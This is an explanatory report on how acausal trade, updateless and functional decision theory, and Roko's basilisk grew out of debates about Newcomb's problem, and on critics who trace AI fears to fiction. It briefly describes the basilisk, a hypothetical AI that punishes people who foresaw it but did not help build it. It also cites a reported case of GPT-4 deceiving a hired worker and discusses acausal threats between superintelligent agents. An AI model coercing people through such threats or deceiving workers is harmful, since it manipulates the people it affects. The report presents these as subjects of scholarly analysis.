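# Acausal trade, updateless reasoning and Roko's basilisk: from decision theory into fiction

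## What are these ideas, and what is disputed about their origin?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Acausal trade, updateless reasoning and Roko's basilisk all belong to it or grew out of it. In an acausal trade, two agents that cannot affect each other each do what the other wants, because each predicts the other's policy. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Roko's basilisk is an argument from 2010 that a future, otherwise benevolent AI might punish people who foresaw it but did not help to create it. All three ideas have counterparts in fiction. Which came first matters because critics often say that fears about AI risk come from science fiction.

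Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the research nonprofit behind the forum in 2010. The forum's writers started from a puzzle about two boxes that philosophers had by then disagreed about for forty years.

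### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. You are in a room with a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record (LessWrong writers call it Omega) has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Nothing you do now changes the contents.

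| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Nozick gave this argument from expected utility, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

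The predictor need not be nearly so good. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, whichever choice you make. Then:

- one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000
- two boxes are worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The two sums are equal when 2*p* × $1,000,000 = $1,001,000, which gives *p* = 0.5005. Above 50.05% accuracy, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value, assuming that you value each dollar as much as the last. *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, a LessWrong post, gives the same figure, as does the philosopher Bermúdez, whom *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes as writing "> 0.5005, to be precise". At 51%, the expected value is $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing. The predictor could therefore be an acquaintance who guesses people's choices slightly better than chance, rather than a godlike being.

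The argument for taking only the opaque box requires that its contents depend on the prediction. If the predictor filled that box for everyone, even a committed one-boxer should take both boxes.

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on probabilities. In each column of the table, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. If the opaque box is full, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, and many of them find it decisive.

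The disagreement comes from two rules for calculating the value of an act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best causal effects. In the formula given in an MIT OpenCourseWare problem set, you multiply the value of doing the act in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then add up the results. The probabilities do not vary with the act, because the act cannot influence the state. If you think the opaque box has a probability *q* of being full, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *q*.

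Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Learning that you are about to take one box is good news because it means you are very probably rich. To compare acts, you therefore use the probability of each state *given* the act, which produced the figures of $990,000 and $11,000.

Causal theorists answer that taking one box is only evidence that the million dollars is there and does not put it there. *The Expected Value Approach* replies that the dominance argument amounts to a bet that Omega has made a mistake. This is a little unfair, because a two-boxer whom the predictor has read correctly still leaves with $1,000, whereas taking only the empty box would have left them with nothing. Causal theorists do have to concede that people who follow their advice mostly leave with $1,000, while one-boxers mostly leave with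 a million. They say that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, and that by the time you are in the room you can no longer affect whether the million is in the box.

Yudkowsky thought this answer inadequate. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* he acknowledged a common view that "Verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to come by" and that the hard part is finding a coherent mathematical theory that recommends one box here without producing absurd results elsewhere. EDT recommends one box, but its critics object that it gives bad advice in other cases, where an act is a symptom of a misfortune but not a cause of it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out his own theory but shelved it because writing it up was turning into a small book.

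### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same split appears in a game with no predictor. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

The usual argument for defecting against a stranger is that it pays more whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, you get $15 by defecting and $10 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Two players who reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

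If the other player is an exact copy of you, in an identical room and thinking identical thoughts, you will both make the same move. The $15 and $0 outcomes therefore cannot happen, and you will get $10 if you cooperate or $1 if you defect. An evidential decision theorist cooperates. A causal decision theorist still defects, because their move does not cause the copy's move, and defecting pays more whatever the copy does. Two causal decision theorists can each foresee that they will finish with $1.

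The likeness need not be perfect here either. Let *c* be the chance that the other player makes the same move as you. Cooperating is worth $10 × *c*, and defecting is worth $1 × *c* + $15 × (1 − *c*). With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more when *c* is above 62.5%. As with the boxes, this reasoning depends on the connection between the two choices. Every theory discussed here recommends defecting against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock would "cooperate" anyway.

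This game is more instructive for what follows than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has presumably studied you, so your earlier self influenced what is in the box. The copies may never have met and do not affect each other, yet each has a reason to care how the other reasons.

### Precommitment

An old remedy for the causal theorist is precommitment, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you might not want to carry out when the time comes. Suppose a causal decision theorist hears about the boxes on Monday, the predictor makes its forecast on Tuesday, and the theorist chooses on Wednesday. On Monday, a binding promise to take one box would *cause* the predictor to fill it. If the predictor is practically infallible, the promise raises the payout from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so the theorist should pay up to $999,000 to make it binding. By Wednesday the same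 person, with the same values, would pay almost $1,000 to be released from the promise.

Threats also depend on precommitment. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it and comes too late to help, so a threat frightens people mainly when they believe its maker cannot back down. Ordinarily they learn of the commitment from something they can observe, such as a letter, a speech or a tripwire. In acausal trade and acausal threats, the parties cannot communicate and have to rely on prediction instead. Updateless reasoning is an attempt to describe an agent that gets the benefit of precommitment without having had an earlier chance to commit.

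### The charge that AI fears come from science fiction

These ideas do not much resemble a film, but many critics trace worries about AI to films. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this charge on the podcast *No Priors* around the turn of 2026. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes him as saying that well-respected people had done damage by painting a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He appreciated that "many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction", but did not think it helpful.

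Huang was less sweeping in the rest of the conversation. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques well respected people* quotes him granting that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by the pessimists, and Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* quotes him as saying it is "too simplistic" to dismiss either camp. He also has money at stake, since his net worth had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began, according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but neither that interest nor his opponents' childhood reading of robot novels makes either side wrong.

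The science writer Philip Ball makes a different version of the charge, which emphasizes the audience. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he says the AI industry has set the terms of debate by "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives" about intelligent machines. On this account, the stories made the public ready to believe a warning, whoever wrote it. A columnist in Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) wondered whether people's views depend on how deeply they "internalized" *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Ball's version, unlike the Salon columnist's, could be true even if no researcher who worries about AI had ever opened a novel.

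The phrase "science fiction" is also used simply as an insult. In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said that prophecies of AI doom have "no rooting in a technical reality" and described the people who make them as a doomsday cult. The words "science-fiction fantasy" are Townhall's, from its report of his remarks, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Sankar traced the belief to a movement that he dates to the early 2000s, but this claim about a community and its ideology doesn't establish where the community got its ideas. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter complains that people exaggerate true events when retelling them. Her example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of GPT-4 deceiving a hired worker into solving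 a visual puzzle for it, which she calls "wildly misleading".

Fiction clearly influences technologists. The novelist Charles Stross, whom Willison quoted on his weblog in November 2023, says wealthy readers of cyberpunk "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Meta took the word "metaverse" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, and Sankar's own employer is named after a seeing stone in *The Lord of the Rings*. These examples show that technologists borrow products, names and ambitions from fiction, but they don't establish whether any particular fear about AI also came from it.

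### Yudkowsky's reply of 2007

The people suspected of drawing on fiction had faced that charge long before. According to LessWrong's entry *Generalization from fictional evidence*, Yudkowsky coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. He later wrote an essay about it, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which *Seq Rerun The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing* dates to 16 October 2007. He wrote in it that when he brought up advanced AI, people replied more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

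Yudkowsky's complaint begins with the storyteller's need to entertain. He borrows an observation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that hardly any film shows humanity suddenly going extinct with no warning and no successors, since there would be little to watch. Storytellers also have to commit to details, while forecasters can assign probabilities to several possibilities or say that they do not know. Yudkowsky parodies a story told the forecaster's way, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

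Yudkowsky also makes a more technical point about where ideas come from. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Picking a single detailed future out of an enormous field might take 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the field to four candidates. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped those 98 bits and let a scriptwriter choose the candidate. The discussion then turns to who would win the war between humans and machines, and nobody asks why there would be a war or what other kinds of mind people might build. Yudkowsky thinks the film distorts people's thinking even when they don't believe it, because they reason from it as they would from a historical case.

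Yudkowsky's essay is mixed evidence about his own sources. It shows that by 2007 he knew the danger of arguing from fiction and had an argument against it, but in it he also admits to having done so himself. When someone cited a character from Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* to make a point about brain-computer interfaces, he answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was arguing about a fictional man's injuries. He had plainly read his science fiction closely, and he may still have had the habit he warned against. His denial therefore cannot settle where the ideas came from, and each one has to be checked separately.

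### The opposite claim, and how to test it

The claim is that philosophers and forum writers first developed acausal trade, updateless reasoning and Roko's basilisk while arguing about Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and that novelists, screenwriters, game designers and musicians took them up later. If that is right, science fiction borrowed at least one family of ideas about AI rather than inventing it.

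These ideas make a good test case for tracing influence because they are so unusual. Many people have independently imagined a machine that turns on its maker, so it is nearly impossible to say who influenced whom. A bargain between two parties who never communicate, and who keep to it only because each can predict the other, is a much more specific idea. Yudkowsky's arithmetic of bits applies here too, since the more exactly a story matches a theory, the less likely it is that the match arose by chance.

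Critics now cite the basilisk as an example of how people in the technology industry think. In September 2026, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* compared it with warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The article argued that both use the same trick, which is to make people accept a terrible machine as inevitable so that they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Readers who learn of the basilisk this way could easily assume that it came from a story.

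Three tests can establish the direction of influence. They are this report's own and come from no earlier study.

The test of date compares when the story was first published or broadcast with when the theory was first stated publicly in a journal, talk or forum post. It can rule out borrowing if the story came first, but it cannot prove that a later story borrowed the idea, because its author may have thought of it independently or shared an older source with the theorist.

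The test of mechanism checks whether a story contains the same idea or only has a similar mood. It has three conditions: no causal channel runs from one agent to the other, each acts on a prediction of the other's policy, and each adopts its policy because the other will predict it. A time traveller who goes back to punish his enemies fails the first condition, since a time machine is a causal channel. So does a god who announces his punishments through prophets, because the prophets carry a message. A computer that torments people out of hatred fails the last condition, because it would behave the same way if nobody had ever foreseen it. All of these may resemble the basilisk, so a reader who relied on resemblance alone would credit it with too many ancestors.

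The test of route requires a documented path from source to borrower. Good evidence would be an author's statement in an interview, a credit, a character who uses the theorists' own terms, or proof that the author was writing on the forum at the time. "Metaverse" passes easily because the word itself is evidence of the borrowing. If a later story has the right mechanism but nobody can show how its author met the idea, we can call borrowing likely at most.

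The same tests apply to the theorists. If a story from before the forum posts contained the full mechanism of an idea, and one of the theorists had demonstrably read it, the claim of priority for that idea would fail and the critics would have an example to support their case.

The tests will not show whether any of these ideas is correct. Yudkowsky made this point with a rhetorical question, suggesting that an issue must be argued "in its own right" however a novelist has depicted it. Suppose a biographer proved that a researcher's fear of AI began with *The Terminator*. We would have a reason to give that fear less weight as testimony, but we would learn nothing new about machines, and any arguments the researcher had since made would be as good or as bad as before. Serious origins don't guarantee that an idea is correct either. Roko based his basilisk on serious decision theory, and most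 of the LessWrong users who discussed his argument rejected it.

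## How did decision theory arrive at updateless reasoning?

Newcomb's problem raised an objection to each of the two standard decision rules. Causal decision theorists mostly leave with only $1,000, and evidential decision theorists seem to mistake symptoms for causes. Between 1983 and 2010, a cognitive scientist, a computer scientist and several LessWrong users looked for a rule that avoided both problems.

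### The question Nozick left open

Nozick thought you should take both boxes, but he doubted that his arguments would convince anyone who disagreed. He therefore asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from some other problems in which one act is better whatever the state of the world, but choosing the alternative would be better news. In those problems, people readily choose the act that is better in every state. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) quotes his question at length.

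In Yudkowsky's example of such a case, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but most chewers carry the gene, so learning that you are about to chew is bad news.

According to CDT you should chew, but according to a naive application of EDT you should abstain. Some evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defense", which holds that you would notice your craving before acting on it, so chewing would then give you no further evidence about your genes. Yudkowsky notes that its proponents believe the same defense leads to taking both boxes.

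To answer Nozick, one-boxers needed a theory that took one box and chewed the gum, and did both for the same reason.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came at the matter from the prisoner's dilemma. In his *Scientific American* column for June 1983, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each was to telephone him with a single choice, to cooperate or defect, and he would use it as their move against each of the other nineteen. The magazine would pay the winnings. In each pairing:

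- two cooperators got $3 each
- two defectors got $1 each
- a defector paired with a cooperator got $5, and the cooperator got nothing

Hofstadter told his friends not to consult anyone and to aim for as much money as possible, without caring whether they beat the others. Each would get $57 (19 × $3) if everyone cooperated, but $19 if everyone defected.

Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each defector got $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator got $3 from each of the five other cooperators, for a total of $15.

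Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperative strategies do well in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner defected with regret and compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem. Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter, because one had flipped a coin and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

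The result suggests that clever people rarely find Hofstadter's argument for themselves, though we can't learn much about people in general from twenty of his friends. He later wished he had stressed the players' rationality in the letter.

Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, every rational player will reach the same one. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. So either everyone cooperates and gets $57 or everyone defects and gets $19, and any rational player prefers $57. This holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. If you had worked out 507 ÷ 13 as 49 and then caught your mistake, you would change your mind about what the other envelopes contained, without supposing that the writing inside them had changed. He called players who reason this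 way, and rely on one another to do so, superrational.

In another game in the column, twenty people learn that a billion dollars will go to whoever sends a telegram within 48 hours, provided that exactly one person sends one. If they all reason alike and either all send or all hold back, nobody wins. Suppose instead that each uses dice to send a telegram with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one does so is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is greatest when *p* is 1/20, where it equals 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. There is then a 36% chance that nobody sends a telegram and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Each player has a 1.9% chance of winning the billion.

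A player whose die comes up wrong will be tempted to send the telegram anyway, since there is no other way left to win. Hofstadter wrote that anyone who did so had never really decided to abide by the die. The superrational player sticks to the plan that looked best before the roll. Hofstadter's argument was very close to updateless reasoning, and it came 26 years before LessWrong users worked out a theory of it.

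Superrationality depends heavily on the players being alike. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game in which twenty people each sit beside a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that he should refrain, but Wolf said he would press. Hofstadter saw that if you hesitate even slightly, the others are probably hesitating too, which gives you more reason to press. He called this "reverberant doubt". Refraining has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others refrain. If they act independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least 89% likely to refrain.

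As Abram Demski notes on the Alignment Forum, Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and relied on examples to convey the idea. Hofstadter said his experiment came from his discomfort with the standard analysis of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, and he didn't credit any story as a source.

### Drescher and the transparent boxes

The computer scientist Gary Drescher applied similar reasoning to a harder form of Newcomb's problem in his book *Good and Real* (2006). In this version both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put a million dollars in the large box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and you can see that the million is there.

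CDT and EDT both tell you to take everything, because you already know whether the million is there. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had used this version in 1978 to attack one-boxing. They thought leaving the $1,000 was plainly absurd, so they concluded that there was a flaw in the argument that one-boxers must be right because they end up rich.

Drescher accepted the conclusion that others found absurd. He regarded people as machines in a deterministic universe and argued that an act can be a means to a goal without causing it, as long as the goal would be met if you acted that way. He concluded that you should leave the $1,000, because a person who would take it would probably be looking at an empty box. He used the same kind of noncausal link to explain why self-interested people have reason to treat others as they would like to be treated. He did not turn the argument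 into a general algorithm that a machine could run.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had been working on such an algorithm for years. He posted a short list of its parts in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) and wrote it up at length the following year. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you treat your decision as the output of a computation and choose as if you were determining that output wherever the computation runs.

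Suppose Andy faces Newcomb's problem after the predictor has simulated him. Yudkowsky draws a causal diagram of the situation and adds a node for the computation that the real and simulated Andy both carry out. For each possible output, he asks what the world would be like if the computation gave that output in both places. If it gives "one box", the simulated Andy takes one box, the predictor fills it, and the real Andy collects the million. A causal decision theorist imagines the real Andy taking one box when the simulated Andy took both. Yudkowsky objects that this would require the same computation to give two different answers.

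All three theories weigh each outcome by its probability, and they differ only in which probability they use:

- EDT uses the probability of the outcome given that you do the act.
- CDT uses its probability if something intervened to make you do the act.
- TDT uses its probability given that your computation outputs the act.

This also gives an answer to Nozick. You should take one box because the predictor's forecast depends on how you decide, and you should chew the gum because your genes don't. Yudkowsky claims to have formalized Hofstadter's superrationality, since two players who run the same computation will both cooperate. He argues that on a large class of problems, a causal or evidential agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless one.

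Yudkowsky postponed the formal algorithm for TDT because he wanted to add further steps to it. He also admitted that an agent using TDT has to imagine impossible worlds. Andy's computation has only one possible output, so when he considers the alternative, he is asking what would happen if a fixed mathematical result were different. Yudkowsky thought every theory of choice has to do something like this, but he had no general account of how to do it.

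Yudkowsky acknowledges the influence of Hofstadter, Nozick and Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. His references list dozens of works, including only one film, *The Matrix*, and "The Story of a Brain", a philosophical tale by Arnold Zuboff from an anthology that Hofstadter co-edited. He does not credit the film or the tale with the theory.

### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, before Yudkowsky had published any of this, LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle that TDT could not settle. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega appears and tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. Omega never lies, and you will never meet it again.

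If you pay, you lose $100 and gain nothing. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth a lot:

- Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950.
- Refusing is worth $0.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. If Omega predicts people who pay and people who refuse equally accurately, paying is better when that accuracy is above 50.5%.

If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you hear of it only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit yourself. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin was deterministic, so they can't take comfort in a parallel world where another version of them gets the $10,000.

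The puzzle depends on updating, which means revising your probabilities when you learn something. In July 2009 the LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asked where the two 0.5s come from once you know how the coin fell. Someone who updates gives tails a probability of 1 and heads 0, and so has no reason to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent following CDT or EDT refuses to pay, and TDT's answer "seems undefined". TDT can take into account that Omega's prediction depends on your computation, but once you have ruled out heads, that prediction no longer earns you anything. Yudkowsky discussed the puzzle in the post "Problems I Can't Solve", which LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* dates to 20 July 2009.

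Some of Nesov's readers were willing to pay. One argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you have to pay when Omega asks. Others changed Omega's request from $100 to fifteen murders. Another reader proposed a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one of the two but don't yet know which, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. The best policy therefore depends on how likely you think you are to meet each predictor.

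Nesov's post refers readers to earlier essays on counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem, and mentions no fiction. He may not have been the first to think of the puzzle. A commenter pointed out that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also discussing decision theory, had described someone named Korff working on much the same idea.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, grew tired of waiting for Yudkowsky's theory. On 13 August 2009 he posted his own, describing it as an attempt to "synthesize some of the ideas discussed in this forum". It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

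In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision program. The program's input is everything the AI remembers and observes, and its output is a decision. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs the decision program, perhaps in several places. For each possible output, the AI works out how the world-program would run, and it returns the output with the best average results over all the worlds it cares about.

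The AI never eliminates worlds based on its observations, but it can ignore any world that its output in the present situation doesn't affect. In counterfactual mugging, its output affects the world where the coin fell the other way, through Omega's prediction, so the AI still has to consider that world.

Dai wrote the puzzle as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with nothing when asked for the money and $10,100 when the coin falls the other way, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by $4,950 on average, the same as Nesov's figure.

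An updateless agent can still use what it learns. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An AI sees each ball as it comes out and must state the probability that the next will be red. Its best policy is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as an updating agent would. The AI uses its observations to determine which part of the policy to carry out, but not to choose a new policy.

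In February 2010 Dai fixed a flaw in this first version, which chose the output for each input separately. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each win $10 if they name different letters. They win if copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B, but if they work out their answers separately, they may both choose A. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the corrected method, in which the agent considers every possible table that assigns an output to each input, picks the table with the highest expected value, and then looks up the output for the input it received.

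Dai listed two open problems. One was how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it is unsure of, including facts about its own output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would handle this. The other was how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. In the comments, a reader asked what would happen if two people each designed an AI, and the AIs then played a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each designer might do best to build an AI that defects, and it was not clear that an updateless agent would cooperate.

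The only outside idea Dai brings in is the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. Dai cites no fiction. In academic philosophy, Christopher Meacham also developed a theory very similar to Dai's, called cohesive decision theory, under which you should act as you would have committed yourself to act.

### Functional decision theory

By 2015 Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had separated two ideas, which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call policy selection and logical counterfactuals in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Policy selection means choosing a whole plan instead of a single act. Logical counterfactuals are suppositions about what would follow if a computation gave a different output. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT), a more general statement of the same approach. Under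 FDT you ask which output of your decision function would lead to the best result. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and used the term subjunctive dependence for the link between things that carry out the same function.

| Theory | What you choose | Do you update first? | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | The output of a computation you share with copies and predictions of yourself | Yes | No settled answer |
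| UDT | In its later form, a whole policy covering everything you might observe | No | Pay |
| FDT | The output of your decision function | Not in the form its defenders usually adopt | Pay, in that form |

### What academic philosophers object to

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he thinks the theory is wrong and why the paper fell short.

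Schwarz's first example is blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. According to FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict you would leave you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because you are already being blackmailed and nothing you choose now can change that. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

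MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an even starker case. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means burning to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take Right, and she explained this in a note. If she had expected you to take Left, she would have put nothing in it. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

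Under FDT, you should take Left. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left carried a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking Right cost $100. Left was the better policy unless you valued avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you now know exactly what will happen if you take each box, and that any sensible theory should recommend the option with the better outcome when you are certain of both outcomes.

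Yudkowsky had already answered this general kind of objection in 2010, when he discussed the transparent boxes. He imagined a woman called Abby who has a brain fault that makes her choose the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. She therefore prefers an "eight percent chance of winning $100" to a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000", and this seems sensible to her. If Abby tested new theories by whether their advice felt right, she could never correct herself. She should instead look at how people who follow each theory fare. The comparison is only partly fair, because Abby loses money whenever her fault operates, while the person who takes Right survives.

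Schwarz doubts that FDT agents fare better than causal agents. They receive fewer threats, but do worse once someone has threatened them. They would do worse still in a world where somebody punished people for following FDT. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, where he imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. A reader answered that you can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory. Defenders of FDT call such problems unfair, and claim only that it succeeds when the outcome depends on what you do or would do, whatever reasoning led you to it.

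That answer deals with the torturing government, but it deals less easily with another of Schwarz's cases. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist in his position. A defender of FDT might exclude this case because it depends on the father's choice as well as the son's, but the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, one of the best examples in FDT's favor, also depends on someone else's choice.

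Both philosophers also raise the problem of impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if you suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give, you can prove that the box is full, that it is empty, or that it contains a round square. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it is computing something different or the same thing in a different notation depends on how you read the display. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no finished account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and without one nobody can say exactly what FDT recommends outside simple cases.

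Another of MacAskill's arguments is weaker. He says a predictor might forecast your choice from your nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both. This predictor is not running anything like your algorithm, so under FDT you should take both boxes, even though one-boxing was supposed to be the theory's main attraction. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this result. They can reasonably do so, since an English person who took only the opaque box would find it empty. Nationality plays the same role as the gene in the gum case.

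Defenders are still answering these critics, as in the August 2025 LessWrong post "Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more conciliatory. It suggests that the LessWrong writers were really studying which commitments it would be good to have made, rather than doing decision theory. These include commitments about situations nobody foresaw, such as Nesov's coin toss. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail if you can. The post proposes a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. Someone who has made this commitment will take the bomb and bitterly regret it, and the post grants that whether a real person could go through with this is an empirical question.

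Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care how its dispositions affect the situations it meets, but he would build a causal decision theorist that cares what happens to others and would therefore cooperate with its copy. He adds that causal agents with a vengeful streak, who would rather bring a blackmailer down than pay, rarely face blackmail either. Changing what an agent cares about in this way doesn't require supposing anything impossible. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks such situations practically never arise. The two sides still disagree about someone who had no chance to commit in advance and now sees the bomb. Schwarz and MacAskill say this person should take the other box.

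## How can agents that never meet trade with or threaten each other?

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays Omega $100 because paying was the better policy before the coin toss. Omega only has to predict the agent and has no goals of its own in the puzzle. If a second agent with its own goals takes Omega's place, and knows that the first agent is predicting it too, the two can do each other favors without ever communicating. This is called acausal trade.

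LessWrong's entry on the subject imagines one agent that mainly wants time and another that mainly wants space. Suppose they are in separate universes, and each has plenty of what the other wants. Each can do little for itself but a lot for the other. Both would do well if each used its universe for the other's benefit, but no message or resource can pass between them. They could still reach that outcome in four steps:

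1. Each agent infers that the other may exist. A superintelligent agent might reason that intelligence helps with almost any goal, so other superintelligent agents have probably arisen elsewhere.
2. Each agent predicts the other's policy. It could simulate the other agent, or ask which program would best serve a goal like the other's.
3. Each agent chooses its own policy, knowing that the other is trying to predict it. Helping agents that would help you pays only if those agents can foresee that you will.
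4. Each agent acts. It spends its resources on the other's goal and never learns whether the other did the same.

### What a trade is worth

Suppose two agents can each make either 1 unit of what they want themselves or 3 units of what the other wants. Each gets 3 units if both produce for the other, and 1 if both produce for themselves. If only one produces for the other, it gets nothing and the other agent gets 4, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

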